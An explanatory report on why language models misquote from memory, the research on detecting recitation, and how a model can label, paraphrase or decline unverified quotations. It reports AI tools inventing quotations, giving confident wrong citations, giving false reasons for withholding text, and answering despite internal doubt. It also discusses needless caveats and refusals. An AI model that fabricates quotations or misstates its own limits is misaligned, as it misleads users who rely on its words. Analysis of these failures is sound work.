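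Bobby Gruenewald, the chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion, said in a 2026 interview that the best model misquotes the most popular translations "at least 15% of the time", and that some models do so as much as 60 per cent of the time (Premier Christian News, *YouVersion CEO warns AI misquotes scripture up to 60% of the time*). The article doesn't name the models, describe a sample of verses or refer to a published method. Gruenewald also said that every word and punctuation mark matters, so the figures might count misplaced commas as misquotations.

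Gruenewald's figures are plausible. For a verse of 30 tokens, a misquotation rate of 15 per cent corresponds to an average probability of about 0.995 for each correct token, and a rate of 60 per cent to about 0.970. A model could therefore be very accurate on each token and still misquote most verses. But without a stated method, the figures are more useful as a warning from somebody who works with the text than as a measurement.

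### How far to trust memory

The table below is for cases when nobody can open the source. Its judgments are rough because much of the evidence comes from open or older models, and a newer model may do better on the texts near the top. Copyright may also limit how much of a book the model should reproduce, as discussed in "What to say when the exact words are not available".

| Text | What memory is likely to supply | How far to trust it for exact words |
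|---|---|---|
| A very famous sentence or verse | The exact words, sometimes mixed with another version | Usually good, if the user names the version |
| A long passage in an old, much-copied translation | Most or all of the wording | Fairly good in larger models, but check every word |
| An obscure verse in a modern translation | The sense, in a blend of translations | Poor |
| The opening of a very famous novel | Near-verbatim text with small changes | Fair for a sentence or two |
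| Later chapters of a famous novel | Anything from near-verbatim text to a new scene with the same characters | Poor, unless tests have shown that this model memorized this book |
| Most other books | Plot, names, ideas and style | Very poor |
| An encyclopedia article | The facts, in new wording | Very poor |
| The reference for a highly cited paper | Title and first author | Good for those two, poor for volume and pages |
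| The reference for a little-cited paper | A plausible record, possibly of a paper that doesn't exist | Very poor |
| A public exam question | The medical point it tests | Very poor |
| A speech or web page from after the model's training | Wording based on what the speaker or site usually says | None |

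## Whether a model can tell that it is reciting

Those ratings are based on the kind of text, because a user rarely knows what a particular model has memorized. A signal from the model as it writes would be more useful. Researchers have looked for one in token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, the model's internal activity and its own statements. Even a reliable signal of recitation would not guarantee that a quotation is accurate, because a model can also recite a popular misquotation.

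### Token probabilities

A model that has memorized a passage tends to give each of its tokens a high probability. The usual summary is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | earlier text))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 6 means that its average uncertainty was that of a choice among six equally likely tokens. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) confirmed that models are far more likely to have memorized low-perplexity passages. But among passages with many copies in the training data, as famous lines have, the ones a model could reproduce and the ones it couldn't had almost the same perplexities.

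Chat models add another difficulty, because they are confident about nearly everything they write. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the uncertainty at each step as entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote its own chat replies, the median entropy was 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). When it read web pages, the median was 1.74. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.02 nats means the likelier one has a probability of about 99.7 per cent. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens. In a stricter comparison, five chat models each processed answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written itself. Memorized text also has low entropy,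 so entropy may be as low when a chat model composes a quotation as when it recites one.

Detecting where a model stops reciting and starts composing would help, as when GPT-4.1 drifted away from the text of *A Game of Thrones*. G. and Lindsey didn't test quotations, but they found that entropy rises after a token that is unusually surprising to the model. A model that departs from its source with an unlikely word might therefore briefly become less certain. If it gives its own word a higher probability than the author's, as Grok 3 may have done when it replaced "bang" with "kick", the change involves no surprising token to detect.

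A low probability can also be misleading, because a model that knows a passage well may spread the probability over several near-verbatim versions. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains this effect, and Llama 1 13B showed it with *The Great Gatsby*.

### Recited, guessed or composed

Prashanth and colleagues also proposed a taxonomy of memorized text, which is now mainly of historical interest. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding.

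| Class | What puts a passage in it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Recite | At least six duplicates in the training data | Software licenses, liturgy, web page boilerplate |
| Reconstruct | A template that repeats or counts upwards | "Go Go Go", numbered lists, chapter indexes |
| Recollect | Neither of these | Often legal or religious text with small variations |

They use "reconstruct" to mean completing a predictable template exactly, which a model can do for a sequence it has never seen. The term does not cover composing a plausible sentence for a speech the model has not memorized. Inexact quotations fall outside this taxonomy because all three classes contain only exact matches.

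A year later, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the classes correspond to different activity inside the model. They used attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. For a 64-token passage, these form a 64-by-64 grid in each attention head, so the researchers trained small image-recognition networks to sort the grids into classes. They tried 54 taxonomies and scored each by its worst class, using

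F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of passages assigned to a class that belong there, and recall is the share of passages in the class that the network found. The 2024 taxonomy, with unmemorized text as a fourth class, scored 64.7 per cent. The networks often confused the "recollect" class with the others, which lowered the score. Dentan and colleagues concluded that "recollect" isn't a distinct mechanism, and that memorizing a passage after only a few exposures may be an illusion.

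The best taxonomy scored 89.0 per cent and has three classes. A memorized passage is a *guess* if its beginning largely determines the rest, for example through repetition, and *recall* otherwise. All other passages are *non-memorized*. Fewer classes make the task easier, but the new taxonomy still beat the best four-class one after the researchers adjusted for this. Guesses depended mostly on the model's lower layers. Recall depended on the highest layers, where each token drew on the few tokens just before it.

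The distinction matters in practice because a model can easily guess some endings without having memorized them. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested whether models had memorized some riddles by giving them the first 40 per cent of each one. After the first 60 per cent, the rest was often just a stock question like "How is that possible?", which a model can supply from knowing how riddles usually end.

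So the Pythia models process text they can reproduce differently from text they can't. Using this difference to flag quotations that may be reconstructed would take several more steps. Dentan and colleagues ran the models on passages from the training data, so even for non-memorized passages, they measured attention weights while the model processed the author's real words. A model composing its own version might produce different attention weights. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers needed the training data to label the passages.

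They also tested equal numbers of recited and non-recited passages, which makes a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be if recitation were rare. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90 per cent of recited passages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If half of all requested passages are recited, 95 per cent of its flags are correct, but that share falls to 27 per cent if only one passage in fifty is recited.

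### Agreement among repeated samples

Anyone can ask a model the same question ten times and compare the answers, without access to its probabilities or weights. The *temperature*, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, has to be above zero, or the answers will agree automatically. Invented details tend to change from one sample to the next, so disagreement is a useful warning.

Agreement between samples is less reassuring. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, put science and trivia questions to four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each wrong answer they drew 15 more samples, and they called the error *self-consistent* if every sample meant the same thing. They then tested how well four kinds of signal separated right answers from wrong ones. In the table, 100 means that a signal always ranked a right answer above a wrong one, and 50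 means it did no better than chance. The ranges cover all four models and both sets of questions.

| Signal | Errors that varied between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 65–86 | 46–63 |
| Agreement in meaning | 82–92 | 36–54 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 67–85 | 53–75 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity | 86–92 | 69–79 |
| The same probe, plus one on a second model | 89–95 | 79–88 |

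A *probe* is a classifier of a model's internal activity, like the one in MCAIR. Tan and colleagues trained each probe on one of two sets of questions and tested it on the other.

The researchers chose the errors in the right-hand column because the samples agreed, so agreement was bound to fail there and the other rows are more informative. Token probabilities were also close to useless on repeated errors. The probes declined least, but they also did worse on these errors. Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. On the science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

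Quotations also need a stricter comparison than the one Tan and colleagues used. They counted two answers as agreeing if they meant the same thing, so a sentence and its paraphrase can pass. Software that checks quotations should compare the words, after normalizing the text as in string matching.

### Misquotations that a model has memorized

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer with a high likelihood on the training data. The test has 817 questions that invite such answers. Its scores for 2021 models are out of date, but the definition explains why a model learns a popular misquotation. The misquotation is common in the training text, so more training on the same text will only make the model more confident in it.

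In *The Empire Strikes Back*, Darth Vader tells Luke "No. I am your father", but many people remember the line as "Luke, I am your father". When LLaMA-7B, an early open model, was asked what Vader says to Luke, it gave the version with "Luke" (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*).

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, made the same mistake when asked the question. The model wrote in its reasoning that the key information was "the exact quote". It then answered "Luke, I am your father" and repeated the line until it reached its length limit. The temperature was zero, so "Luke" was the model's most likely continuation at that point rather than a chance result of sampling. A second version with extra training answered "I am your father", leaving out the "No".

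The grading in Li and colleagues' study counted LLaMA-7B's misquotation as true. It also marked a correct quotation as false. When asked for the Queen's exact words to her mirror in *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, the model had replied "Magic mirror on the wall, who is the fairest one of all?", which matches the reference answer.

A model can also attribute memorized wording to the wrong person. LLaMA-7B attributed "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato, while the reference answer credits George Santayana. Even if every sample reproduced the quotation correctly, their agreement on the wording would not show who wrote it.

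### Ten samples of three lines

Suppose somebody asks a model, without access to the sources, for three quotations ten times each. The first is what Dorothy says to Toto on reaching Oz, the second is the warning about unchecked citations from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, and the third is Darth Vader's line. All the counts below are invented.

| Request | What the ten samples contain | Largest identical group |
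|---|---|---|
| Dorothy to Toto | Nine have "Toto, I've a feeling we're not in Kansas anymore", and one has "I have a feeling" | 9 |
| The warning in *Noland* | Ten different sentences about a lawyer's duty to read cited cases | 1 |
| Vader to Luke | All ten have "Luke, I am your father" | 10 |

The high agreement on Dorothy's line suggests that the model has memorized it, and the majority version is correct. A single answer still isn't enough, because a user who asked only once might have received the one sample that differed.

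The samples for *Noland* all attribute the same meaning to the court, but the wording differs in every sample. A check that compared only meanings would report high confidence, even though the differences in wording show that the model composed the quotations.

Vader's line has the highest agreement of the three and is the only one where the samples agree on the wrong words. Nothing in the ten answers distinguishes it from a correct quotation, and drawing a hundred samples instead of ten wouldn't help.

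A second set of invented numbers shows how much full agreement is worth. Out of 100 requests, suppose the model has memorized the right words for 30 and a misquotation for 10, and that it composes the other 60. Suppose also that all ten samples agree for 80 per cent of the memorized lines, right or wrong, and for 5 per cent of the composed ones. Then 35 requests show full agreement:

30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.05 = 24 + 8 + 3

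Of those 35 quotations, 24 (69 per cent) are exact, compared with 30 per cent of all the requests. Eight of the eleven errors are misquotations, which only a check against the source can reliably remove.

Asking a second model might catch a few of the misquotations that the first repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 per cent of the time. Models probably share popular misquotations more often than other errors, because these misquotations circulate in the web text that most models learn from.

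### Probes and the decision to answer

Li and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe used the output of a single attention head and classified 83.3 per cent of held-out answers correctly. The model wrote true answers much less often than that, so it contained some information about truth that its answers didn't reflect.

The researchers then tried to use that information by pushing the model's internal activity in the direction associated with true answers. The model's version of Vader's line no longer included "Luke". For the line credited to Plato, the model now replied that it "is not found in any of his works". But Dorothy's line, which had been correct, became "Toto, I have no comment on your question." Over the 16 questions about misquotations, four answers changed from false to true and two from true to false.

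A probe like this is trained on labels for truth, which is a looser standard than exact wording. "Lawyers must read the cases they cite" accurately paraphrases *Noland*, so a good truth probe should accept it even inside quotation marks. A probe for exact quotations would need training examples that have the right meaning but the wrong words. The section "Training a model to label reconstructed text" covers the use of confidence signals in training.

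A study from September 2026 looked at an earlier point, the choice between answering and abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared two scores just before a model writes its first token:

margin = score of the strongest token that starts an answer − score of the strongest token that starts an abstention

The margin compares tokens that begin phrases like "Don't know", which count as abstention, with the rest of the vocabulary, which counts as an answer. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. On average, the margin was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81 per cent of the time. The models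 still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to typically about 5 per cent of each model's components. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Even when the researchers multiplied the output of the abstaining components by 1,000, the models still favoured an answer for some unanswerable questions. A small classifier that used the activity of all these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It also cut needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent of answerable questions.

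This is good evidence that a model can contain a signal of doubt and answer anyway. It has little bearing on exact wording, because the unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked the passage needed to answer them. "What does Darth Vader say to Luke?" is answerable, so a misquotation in reply would be a wrong answer to an answerable question, which Nguyen and colleagues exclude from their scope. They also measured the margin before the first token, but a quotation may start correctly and go wrong forty tokens later.

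### Asking the model

The simplest check is to ask the model. When Tan and colleagues asked models whether their answers were true, this worked moderately well on errors that varied, but for one model it was barely better than chance on the science errors that repeated. A model's statement about its own answer is useful only if it depends on what happened inside the model, which some experiments have tested directly.

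In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding the pattern of internal activity that represents bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the bread pattern after the reply. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the reply, not just on whether "bread" looked odd in the text.

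The ability is unreliable. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected and named a concept he had added to its activity only about 20 per cent of the time, and he writes that failures "remain the norm". In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognized 9 to 35 per cent of inserted passages that contradicted its usual preferences, and never denied writing text that was its own.

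A model's statement is also not a readout of its token probabilities. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They could reverse the verdict by changing only the stored information about the user's question, even after the answer was complete. The part of the change that affected the verdict was entirely outside the internal patterns that track surprise and entropy. The model seems to have compared the topic of its answer with the topic it had been about to choose.

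All of these experiments test whether the words in a model's output are the ones it was going to write. That could detect words that someone else inserted, but it doesn't distinguish recited quotations from reconstructed ones, because the model produces both itself. If a user asks a model whether it meant to write the misquotation "Luke, I am your father", it can truthfully say that it did.

It may be more useful to ask the model whether people often misquote the line. Articles about famous misquotations are in the training data too, and LLaMA-7B's corrected answer about Plato suggests that a model can hold both the error and the correction. The question tests the model's knowledge of the quotation's history, so it can help only with misquotations famous enough that somebody has written about them.

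## What to say when the exact words are not available

A model can't reliably tell whether it is reciting a text or reconstructing it, so it can't promise that a quotation from memory is exact. It can truthfully report whether it had the source open, as long as the software keeps a record of this. If the model has tried its tools and still can't get the text, it can answer in five ways, which it can combine.

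| Answer | When it helps | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Decline, and say where the text is | The user needs exact words and can reach the source | The model makes up the location |
| Ask the user to paste the text | The user probably has a copy | The user's copy is itself a misquotation |
| Paraphrase without quotation marks | The user needs the substance, and the model knows it | The model knows only what the speaker usually says |
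| Give a short remembered fragment, labelled as recalled | The line is famous | The famous version is wrong, or the fragment leaves out a condition |
| Give a longer reconstruction, labelled as such | The user wants an imitation, or clues for finding the original | The user needs something to quote |

Declining to quote carries the least risk of a false quotation, but a refusal alone doesn't help the user find the words. The model should name the document and where it is published, such as on a court's website or in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. It should be wary of adding a page number from memory, because page numbers were among the least reliable details when Niimi tested GPT-4.1 on academic references.

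Asking for the text works well if the user already has it open, but is annoying if the model could have fetched the page itself. The model can also lose text that the user has already supplied. OpenAI (2025) notes in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, that ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that grows too long, and that users may not know which parts the model can still access. Someone who pasted a contract two hours ago will reasonably expect the model to quote from it. If the contract has been dropped, the model should tell the user and ask for the clause again.

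A paraphrase must still be faithful to the speaker's meaning. Removing the quotation marks would not have made the Poilievre passage accurate, because it also misrepresented his position. The model should therefore label a paraphrase from memory too. If it knows only a speaker's general views, it should present them as general views and not as the content of a particular speech.

A model should keep remembered fragments short, because every extra token is another chance for error. If a fragment includes a distinctive phrase, the user can often find the full text by searching for it.

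Longer reconstructions are the hardest to justify when a user has asked for exact words. A paragraph in the speaker's voice adds nothing to a paraphrase except the look of a quotation, and a paraphrase such as "She argued that the bridge was unsafe" is much harder to mistake for one. Longer reconstructions do have legitimate uses when the user hasn't asked for exact words. A playwright may want a speech in Winston Churchill's manner, and somebody trying to identify a half-remembered poem might recognise it from a rough version.

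### Four requests

In these examples, no tool can open the source. The podcast and the meeting are invented, and so are the answers.

A user asks what exactly Churchill said he had to offer when he became prime minister. A poor answer would be "I have nothing to offer but blood, sweat and tears," with no label. That is the popular version, and it leaves out "toil". Refusing would also be a poor answer, because the line is so famous that the model very probably knows it. This is better:

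> "I have nothing to offer but blood, toil, tears and sweat." That's from memory. Churchill said it in the House of Commons on 13 May 1940, and people often shorten it to "blood, sweat and tears". Hansard for that day has the official text if you need to cite it.

The label takes two words. Mentioning the popular version helps as well, because otherwise the user might "correct" the real line.

The next user wants the host's exact words about the Oslo crossing in episode 41 of *Slow Ferries*, a podcast with a few hundred listeners. A poor answer would be that the host said something like, "Honestly, the Oslo crossing is the one that keeps me up at night." The phrase "something like" is a hedge about the wording, and it implies that the model at least knows the gist. In fact it knows nothing about the episode. A better answer would be:

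> I couldn't find a transcript of episode 41, so I don't know what the host said about the Oslo crossing. If your podcast app shows a transcript, you could paste that part here and I'll copy out the sentence. Automatic transcripts contain mistakes, so I'd check the sentence against the audio before you publish it.

A lawyer asks for the paragraph in *Noland v. Land of the Free* about reading citations, for a brief due that afternoon. Suppose the model answers that, according to the court, "counsel bears a personal and non-delegable duty to read every authority cited", and adds, "Please verify before filing." The idea is right and the sentence sounds like a judge, but the model made it up. The warning doesn't help much, because it leaves the checking to somebody in a hurry who now has a finished sentence to paste. A better answer withholds the sentence:

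> I don't have the opinion open, and a filing needs the court's exact words, so I won't quote it from memory. As I recall, the judges warned that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. The California courts publish their opinions online, and if you attach this one, I'll copy the paragraph and give you the page number.

The lawyer still has to check the paraphrase before relying on it, which is why it begins with "as I recall".

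In the last case, a user asks exactly what a manager said about the user's promotion in a private meeting on Tuesday. The poor answer is "We value your work, but the timing isn't right this year." The meeting can't have been in the training data, so the model doesn't have even an uncertain memory of it. It has written what managers tend to say, and the user might repeat it in a formal complaint.

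It would also be wrong to reply automatically that an AI has no access to meetings, because the user may have connected a calendar or a note-taking app. Anthropic's *System Prompts* publishes the standing instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation in the company's apps. Under the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, the model may tell a user that it lacks access to something only after it has searched for a suitable tool. If it has searched and found nothing, it could answer:

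> I checked the tools connected to this chat and found no recording, transcript or notes from Tuesday's meeting, so I can't tell you what your manager said. If you have notes, you can attach them. Otherwise I can help you write down what you remember, as your own recollection, or draft an email asking your manager to confirm it.

### What developers ask of their models

Under a general rule in OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. In the lawyer's case, the model can't supply the exact paragraph, but it can give the substance of the warning and explain where to find the opinion.

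OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification should matter when a user asks for the text of a speech that nobody gave.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganized the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Falsely claiming to have opened a page or presenting a guess as a quotation would violate this value.

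Of its core values, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains this as grasping what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. That is usually good advice, but a user who asks for exact words means the request literally, so a model that supplied something similar would have misread the intent.

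Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model how to handle difficult cases. A real quotation that the model can recall only partly is one such case.

Users can ask for invented quotations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. A playwright who asks for a made-up Churchill speech has given such an instruction, but a student who asks for "a good Churchill line about courage" has not, so the model shouldn't invent one and attribute it to Churchill.

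Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have in a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes this document as a crucial part of training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. OpenAI says something similar about its Model Spec. Both documents are therefore evidence of what the companies want, but only weak evidence of how a model will answer a particular request.

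The instructions for Opus 4.7 are more concrete. Claude should check whether an image is present, because the user may have forgotten to upload it. If a request refers to a missing attachment and can't be answered without it, Claude should ask for it at the start. If a tool could supply missing information, Claude should use it before asking the user to look the information up.

Under one of the instructions, Claude avoids writing persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures. But that rule is about persuasion, and the reporter in the Poilievre case wanted a factual record of what Poilievre had said. Nobody involved thought they were dealing with fiction.

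None of these rules tells a model what to do when it knows roughly what somebody said but doesn't have the words. OpenAI's 2025 rules on conflicting instructions do mention quoted text, but the concern there is that a quoted passage might contain commands, which the model should ignore by default. For accuracy, the model has to work from the general rules on honesty. A developer who builds a quotation tool can be more specific, and may need to be, since Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API. The instruction could be short:

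A language model should put a real person's words in quotation marks only if it can see them in its context. It may quote a short, famous line from memory if it says right beside the line that it is from memory. Otherwise, it should paraphrase and tell the user where to find the text.

### Are warnings worth reading?

A reasonable objection is that people stop reading constant warnings. The warnings also make good answers worse, because a user has to read past an apology to reach the right Churchill line. Developers seem to agree, at least partly. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and said in its release notes that the update reflected user feedback. The prompt for Opus 4.7 likewise includes an instruction for Claude to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer.

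The objection is right about general warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a user 100 quotations. It copied 70 correctly from open sources and produced the other 30 from memory, and only 10 of those 30 are exact. If all 100 carry the same warning, one in five of the labelled quotations is wrong, and the user has to check every one to find the errors. If only the 30 remembered quotations carry a label, two in three of the labelled ones are wrong, and the user can find every error by checking those 30. The label is unnecessary for the 10 that are exact, but leaving it off the 70 copied quotations saves the user from checking them.

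What the label says also matters. Words like "probably" and "I believe" are a poor choice, partly because readers disagree about what they mean. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent a hedged statement by a spread of probabilities, one for each way a reader might take it. They use a Beta distribution, which has two parameters:

average perceived confidence = α ÷ (α + β)

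strength of agreement = α + β

With α = 8 and β = 2, readers' average confidence in the statement is 0.8, and most readers are somewhere near it. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the average is the same, but most readers take the statement as nearly certain and a few take it as nearly worthless, so a writer who chose the hedge to mean "80 per cent" would have misinformed almost all of them.

Yeh and colleagues then measure how far readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning whether the statement was true:

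divergence = (α + β) × KL(beliefs afterwards ‖ beliefs before)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It was 2.93 for wrong answers that sounded confident to nearly everybody (average 0.81, agreement 25.8), and 0.49 for wrong answers that sounded less confident and divided readers (average 0.66, agreement 1.0). By this measure, a false quotation does most harm when everyone agrees that it sounds certain, and quotation marks without a label will often make it sound that way.

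The system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using answers known to be right or wrong, and rewrites the answer with hedges meant to convey the corrected level of confidence. It reduced the divergence by up to 66 per cent and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by up to 58 per cent. The result supports choosing hedges carefully, but language models rated the hedges, so it doesn't show how people read them or whether people start to skip them after seeing them many times.

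Even a perfectly calibrated hedge is ambiguous in front of a quotation. If a model writes that Churchill "probably" said something, the doubt could be about the speaker, the occasion or the wording. "From memory" is better because the user learns where the words came from and can decide how much that matters for a birthday card or a court filing. Some users may assume that a computer's memory is exact, so "from memory, not checked" is safer. Both labels are more specific than the vague phrases that MCAIR's disclosure standard ruled out.

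Direct evidence on whether people act on such labels would be more useful than this reasoning. Until someone collects it, the best argument for a specific label is that it adds just a few words and appears only where there is something to check.

### Whether a label survives copying

Someone may read a quotation without seeing the label that came with it. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI and its effect on what people believe, came out in May 2026. Within a week, the New York Times reported that it contained quotations made up by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotations that remained after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

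The book did have a label of a kind, since Rosenbaum disclosed in the acknowledgments that he had used AI. He says he used it to organize research, summarize documents and refine language. A reader can't learn anything about a particular quotation from a note like that, and it evidently didn't lead the editors to check every quotation. They caught broken links, false reference numbers and quotations with no source, but by Rosenbaum's account, some of the errors that "read cleanly" got through.

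He doesn't say whether the AI tools ever marked a passage as uncertain, so the case isn't a direct test of labels. But it does show how many times a label could have been lost. Suppose each of the 26 quotations had started with a label, and each label had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each editorial round. After five rounds, only about 15 labels would have remained. The 90 per cent is a guess and probably too high, because editors are supposed to remove stray notes.

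Rosenbaum also writes that the AI "fixed" some quotations it could supposedly improve. If so, a quotation might have been correct when it entered the draft and wrong by the time the book went to print. A label attached at the start would then be misleading, because a later edit had changed the words it was attached to. The remedy is to store the checked wording with its source and run the string match again after the last edit, which would catch changes made by either an AI tool or a human editor.

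People often copy just the quotation, so a label inside the passage, such as "[from memory, not checked]", is more likely to be copied with it than a warning at the end of the answer. Somebody would have to delete the label on purpose. An application could also add it automatically whenever a user copies an unverified quotation. The best option is a paraphrase that can't be mistaken for the speaker's own words. In Benj Edwards's account of the Ars Technica story, a paraphrase became a quotation somewhere between ChatGPT and his notes. This would have been less likely if the paraphrase had begun "Shambaugh worries that".

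Rosenbaum's article contains a milder example. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply in quotation marks, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". He told his readers where the words came from, but someone who copies the line with its credit could easily take it for a statement by the company, and nothing in the article suggests that the company ever made it.

### Withholding text the model could recite

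Sometimes a model could produce the exact words, but its developer doesn't want it to because they are under copyright. Developers have become more concerned about this since the German case *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs by well-known German writers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that its models learn general patterns and don't store specific pieces of training data.

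On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely sided with GEMA. It found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that the lyrics could be extracted without deceptive prompting, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Because the court counted the memorized lyrics in the weights as copies, preventing a model from printing them would not have removed the whole problem. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the text and data mining exception. The judges considered the exception so clearly inapplicable that they saw no need to refer the point to the European Court of Justice.

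The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that attributing altered lyrics to their writers violated the writers' personality rights (PwC Deutschland, *LG München*, 2025). OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it disagreed with the ruling, which it said covered only a limited set of lyrics. The judgment was not final as of May 2026, when Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

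Whatever the appeal court decides, developers have a reason to limit recitation, which the model then has to explain. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 Model Spec, lists separate sections titled "Respect Creators and Their Rights" and "Do not lie". A model can follow both. If a user asks for the full lyrics of a recent song, it shouldn't answer, "I don't have access to those lyrics." The user will take that to mean the model can't produce the words. That may be false, even if the answer could be defended with OpenAI's argument in Munich that the weights don't store particular texts.

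The real reason is also more useful to the user. Someone who believes the model lacks the text may waste time pasting it in, only to meet the same limit on printing it. Someone who knows that copyright is the obstacle can go to a licensed lyrics site, or ask for a summary or a short quotation instead. A truthful answer could be:

> I won't reproduce the full lyrics because they're under copyright. I can summarize the song or discuss a particular line, and a licensed lyrics site will have the complete text.

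This answer also avoids the mistake of claiming that the model knows the lyrics by heart. If the user asks whether the model has memorized the song, it should reply that it may be able to reproduce some of the lyrics but can't tell how accurately. A developer can also train a model to paraphrase text it could otherwise recite, as in ParaPO (see "Training a model to label reconstructed text"). After such training, "I can't reliably give you the exact words" may well be true. But copyright could still be the reason the model won't print a copy that the user has pasted in, so the model should give whichever reason applies.

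## Testing how a model handles requests for exact words

A developer can put all of these rules in a prompt and still not know whether the model follows them. The largest published tests of quotation come from journalists, who checked answers about the news, and from researchers who checked quotations from Islamic scripture. Both groups mostly scored whether the words were right and paid little attention to whether the model had told the user where the words came from.

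### Finding the article behind a quotation

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools by giving them an excerpt and asking for its source, the reverse of asking for somebody's exact words (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025, *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*). The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all (Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The excerpts were easy to trace, because a Google search for any of them returned the original article among the first three results.

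The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. Grok 3 also gave 154 links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles it was tested on, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

The researchers recorded refusals separately from errors, which makes the results more informative. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the publishers blocked its crawler. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave definite answers when they should have declined. Counting only right answers or only wrong ones would therefore lead to opposite choices between the paid and free tools.

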